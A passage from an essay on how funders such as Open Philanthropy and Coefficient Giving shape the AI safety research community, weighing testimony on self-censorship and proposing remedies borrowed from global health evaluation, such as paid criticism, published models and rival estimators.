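*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human existence have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. The paper examines online forums, careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and concludes that the community's recruitment and research reinforce each other.

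Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the same books as its members, follows forum debates about doing the most good, and then takes a job building language models at a technology company. The student might hold the community's beliefs for years before applying for a grant. If this path is common, a funder has more influence by paying for student groups, courses and fellowships than by pressing established researchers to change their conclusions. But the paper asks how the community sustains itself, and a shared culture could have formed without any one funder's encouragement.

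The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX comes close to testing whether grantees agreed with their funder only for its money. In 2022, FTX's charitable arm supported many organisations and projects in this community through its Future Fund. FTX went bankrupt that year and the fund dissolved, which removed the financial reason to agree with it, but the community's influence continued to grow. The test is weak because Open Philanthropy was still funding the field, and many grantees might have hoped for its support next.

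Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's faults by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths. Much of their work appears on forums without formal peer review. Peer review was a weak check on IHME's work, but university departments have many sources of income, and a reviewer from outside the field is less likely to need the same funder's money.

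The most direct testimony comes from online arguments around 2024, in which several people in the field criticised Open Philanthropy by name. They said it avoided controversial people and right-leaning policy work. By their account, organisations learned to stay within these limits without anyone telling them to, because those that didn't received less money. One critic also claimed that Open Philanthropy had tried to restrain people who wanted to warn politicians bluntly about the dangers of AI.

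Its staff replied that most guesses about why they had turned down a grant were wrong, and that a rejection often meant only that another funder was a better fit. They said they had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with them on fundamental points, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. They conceded that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy, but said they recommended such work to other donors. They added that good proposals were scarcer than money.

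Both sides had a motive to prefer their own account. Disappointed applicants may mistake a rejection for a policy, and a funder's staff want to appear open-minded. One critic guessed, though quite unsure, that Redwood Research could no longer get the funder's money, but Redwood received its grant of more than $70 million in 2026. The critic may have been wrong at the time, or the funder may have changed its position since, but in either case the funder had not ruled Redwood out permanently.

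Staff also collected public examples of grantees and colleagues criticising AI companies. These partly answer Campos and Schiff's concern that close social ties between funders and AI companies could make it hard to fund anything too hostile to the industry. But the examples don't show how freely grantees criticise Coefficient Giving itself, which matters more to anyone worried about its analytic authority.

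The evidence of selection is better among the funder's own staff. A member of its AI team, encouraging people to apply for jobs there, wrote that applicants with big disagreements about strategy would be in good company, but that those who had especially basic disagreements or rejected many of the team's choices would probably be unhappy. This is sensible advice that most employers could give, but it also means that the people who assess grants are unlikely to include anyone who thinks the whole programme is a mistake.

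None of this testimony shows how common self-censorship is. A confidential survey would help, as it would with health officials' opinions of IHME, and it would be easier to run in AI safety, which is a smaller field. Researchers could give their probability of catastrophe and say whether they would publish it.

### Which remedies transfer

The following judgements about remedies are also inferences from global health, since few of the remedies have had a comparable trial in AI safety.

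Paid criticism partly carries over to AI safety, where prize competitions already exist. Entrants to GiveWell's contest could show how a correction changed the result, but an essay arguing that the risk of catastrophe is 1% instead of 10% offers no such demonstration, and the judges may reward whatever they find plausible. It would help to include judges who don't work for the funder or depend on it, and to attract critics who, like Alex Bates in GiveWell's contest, have careers elsewhere.

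Published models transfer well to capability forecasts, because outsiders can rerun them when new data arrive. They are also useful for catastrophe estimates. Suppose that in one model a catastrophe requires four steps, each 60% likely given the ones before it. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. If each step is 80% likely, it is about 41%. Two people with fairly similar opinions on every step can therefore end up with very different totals. Publishing the steps lets them find the one they disagree on most, though it won't show which of them is right.

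Hoffman recommended that Open Philanthropy share tentative models before it was ready to act on them, so that outsiders could suggest corrections and donors who disagreed could give elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's current speed may make sharing models this early harder. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. GiveWell fell behind in publishing its reasons even at a slower pace.

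A funder can move quickly and still be open. Manifund, a small platform where individual grantmakers decide independently, can make grants within days and keeps everything public. Its 234 grants in 2025 came to only about $6 million, or roughly $26,000 each. A funder giving tens of millions of dollars to one organisation has more to explain, and some AI safety work involves details that would be dangerous to publish.

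Rival estimators with separate funding are probably the most valuable thing for AI safety to borrow from global health. GiveWell discovered that it had underestimated malaria in Chad because a UN group had published a different figure. AI safety has several groups that measure capabilities, but a second group adds less if it has the same main funder, uses the same data and recruits from the same forums. A reader commenting on *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* suggested supporting other global health evaluators, such as the Happier Lives Institute, and a new donor could do something similar in AI safety. Epoch's renewal is worth about $23 million a year, and a tenth of that would pay for a small group to recheck Epoch's most influential results. An AI company could easily afford to fund such a group, but it would have a conflict of interest because its income depends partly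 on how capable and how safe people think its products are.

Separating forecasters from grantmakers is harder. Hoffman saw three straightforward ways to remove the conflict between Good Ventures and its advisers. The foundation could employ the advisers openly as its own staff, give them money without conditions, or spend the money some other way. Unconditional funding would free the grantmakers from having to persuade the donors, but researchers would still have to persuade the grantmakers. IHME shows that moving the analysis to another institution doesn't remove the dependence either, if the funder can approve that institution's leaders and decide whether to renew its grant.

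Complete separation would also have a drawback. Campos and Schiff note that AI changes so quickly that funders need grantmakers with technical knowledge, who are hard to hire and keep. These grantmakers will have their own forecasts, and it would be odd to forbid them to write any down. It would be more practical to let them publish and have somebody else score their forecasts and those of their grantees. The funder could also give forecasting groups longer grants and have no say over who leads the groups. Epoch's latest grant lasts three years and IHME's lasts ten, so Epoch will have to satisfy its funder again much sooner.
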